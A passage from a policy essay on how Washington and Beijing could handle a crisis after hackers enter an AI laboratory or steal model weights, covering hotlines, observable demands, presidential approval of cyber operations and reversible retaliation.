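A hotline is useful only if someone answers it, and Chinese officials have not always taken American calls during a crisis. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, they did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. On the day the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Buchanan and Cunningham found in 2020 that the two countries had no crisis channel specifically for cyberspace. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which could fill part of that gap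 if both sides name the officials who will answer at any hour and rehearse calls before a crisis.

Even with a good connection to Beijing, Washington couldn't check a claim that Chinese hackers were in a laboratory's network only to spy, and the hackers could change their purpose the next day. In a private warning, Washington should therefore ask for something that the laboratory can observe. It could tell Beijing to withdraw its hackers from the training network within 48 hours and say that the United States will treat any change to the weights as sabotage. The laboratory could see whether the known intruders left, though others might remain hidden. The warning would reveal to the intruders that the laboratory had found them, so the laboratory should protect clean copies of its files first.

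The United States can also limit its own cyber operations. In 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive that required presidential approval for any cyber operation, including spying, reasonably likely to have serious consequences. President Trump gave commanders more freedom in 2018, which made operations faster but left fewer officials able to stop one. After a model theft, the president should personally approve any entry into a Chinese military network, even if only to find the stolen copy. Agencies should stay out of nuclear command systems, because no stolen model is worth making China doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

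If Washington retaliates, it should start with reversible measures and pause after each one, as in the phased plan for sanctions. A pause gives the other side time to investigate and US officials time to find their own mistakes. But the thief can also use the pause to make more copies, so this approach is better suited to influencing the thief's behaviour than to erasing the file.

The victim can easily promise to lift sanctions once stated conditions are met, but a promise to end covert sabotage is much harder to make believable. Even after the sabotage ends, the thief may blame the victim for ordinary faults in its data centre and retaliate. To prevent this, the victim would have to tell the thief privately that the sabotage was over, which would mean admitting responsibility for it.
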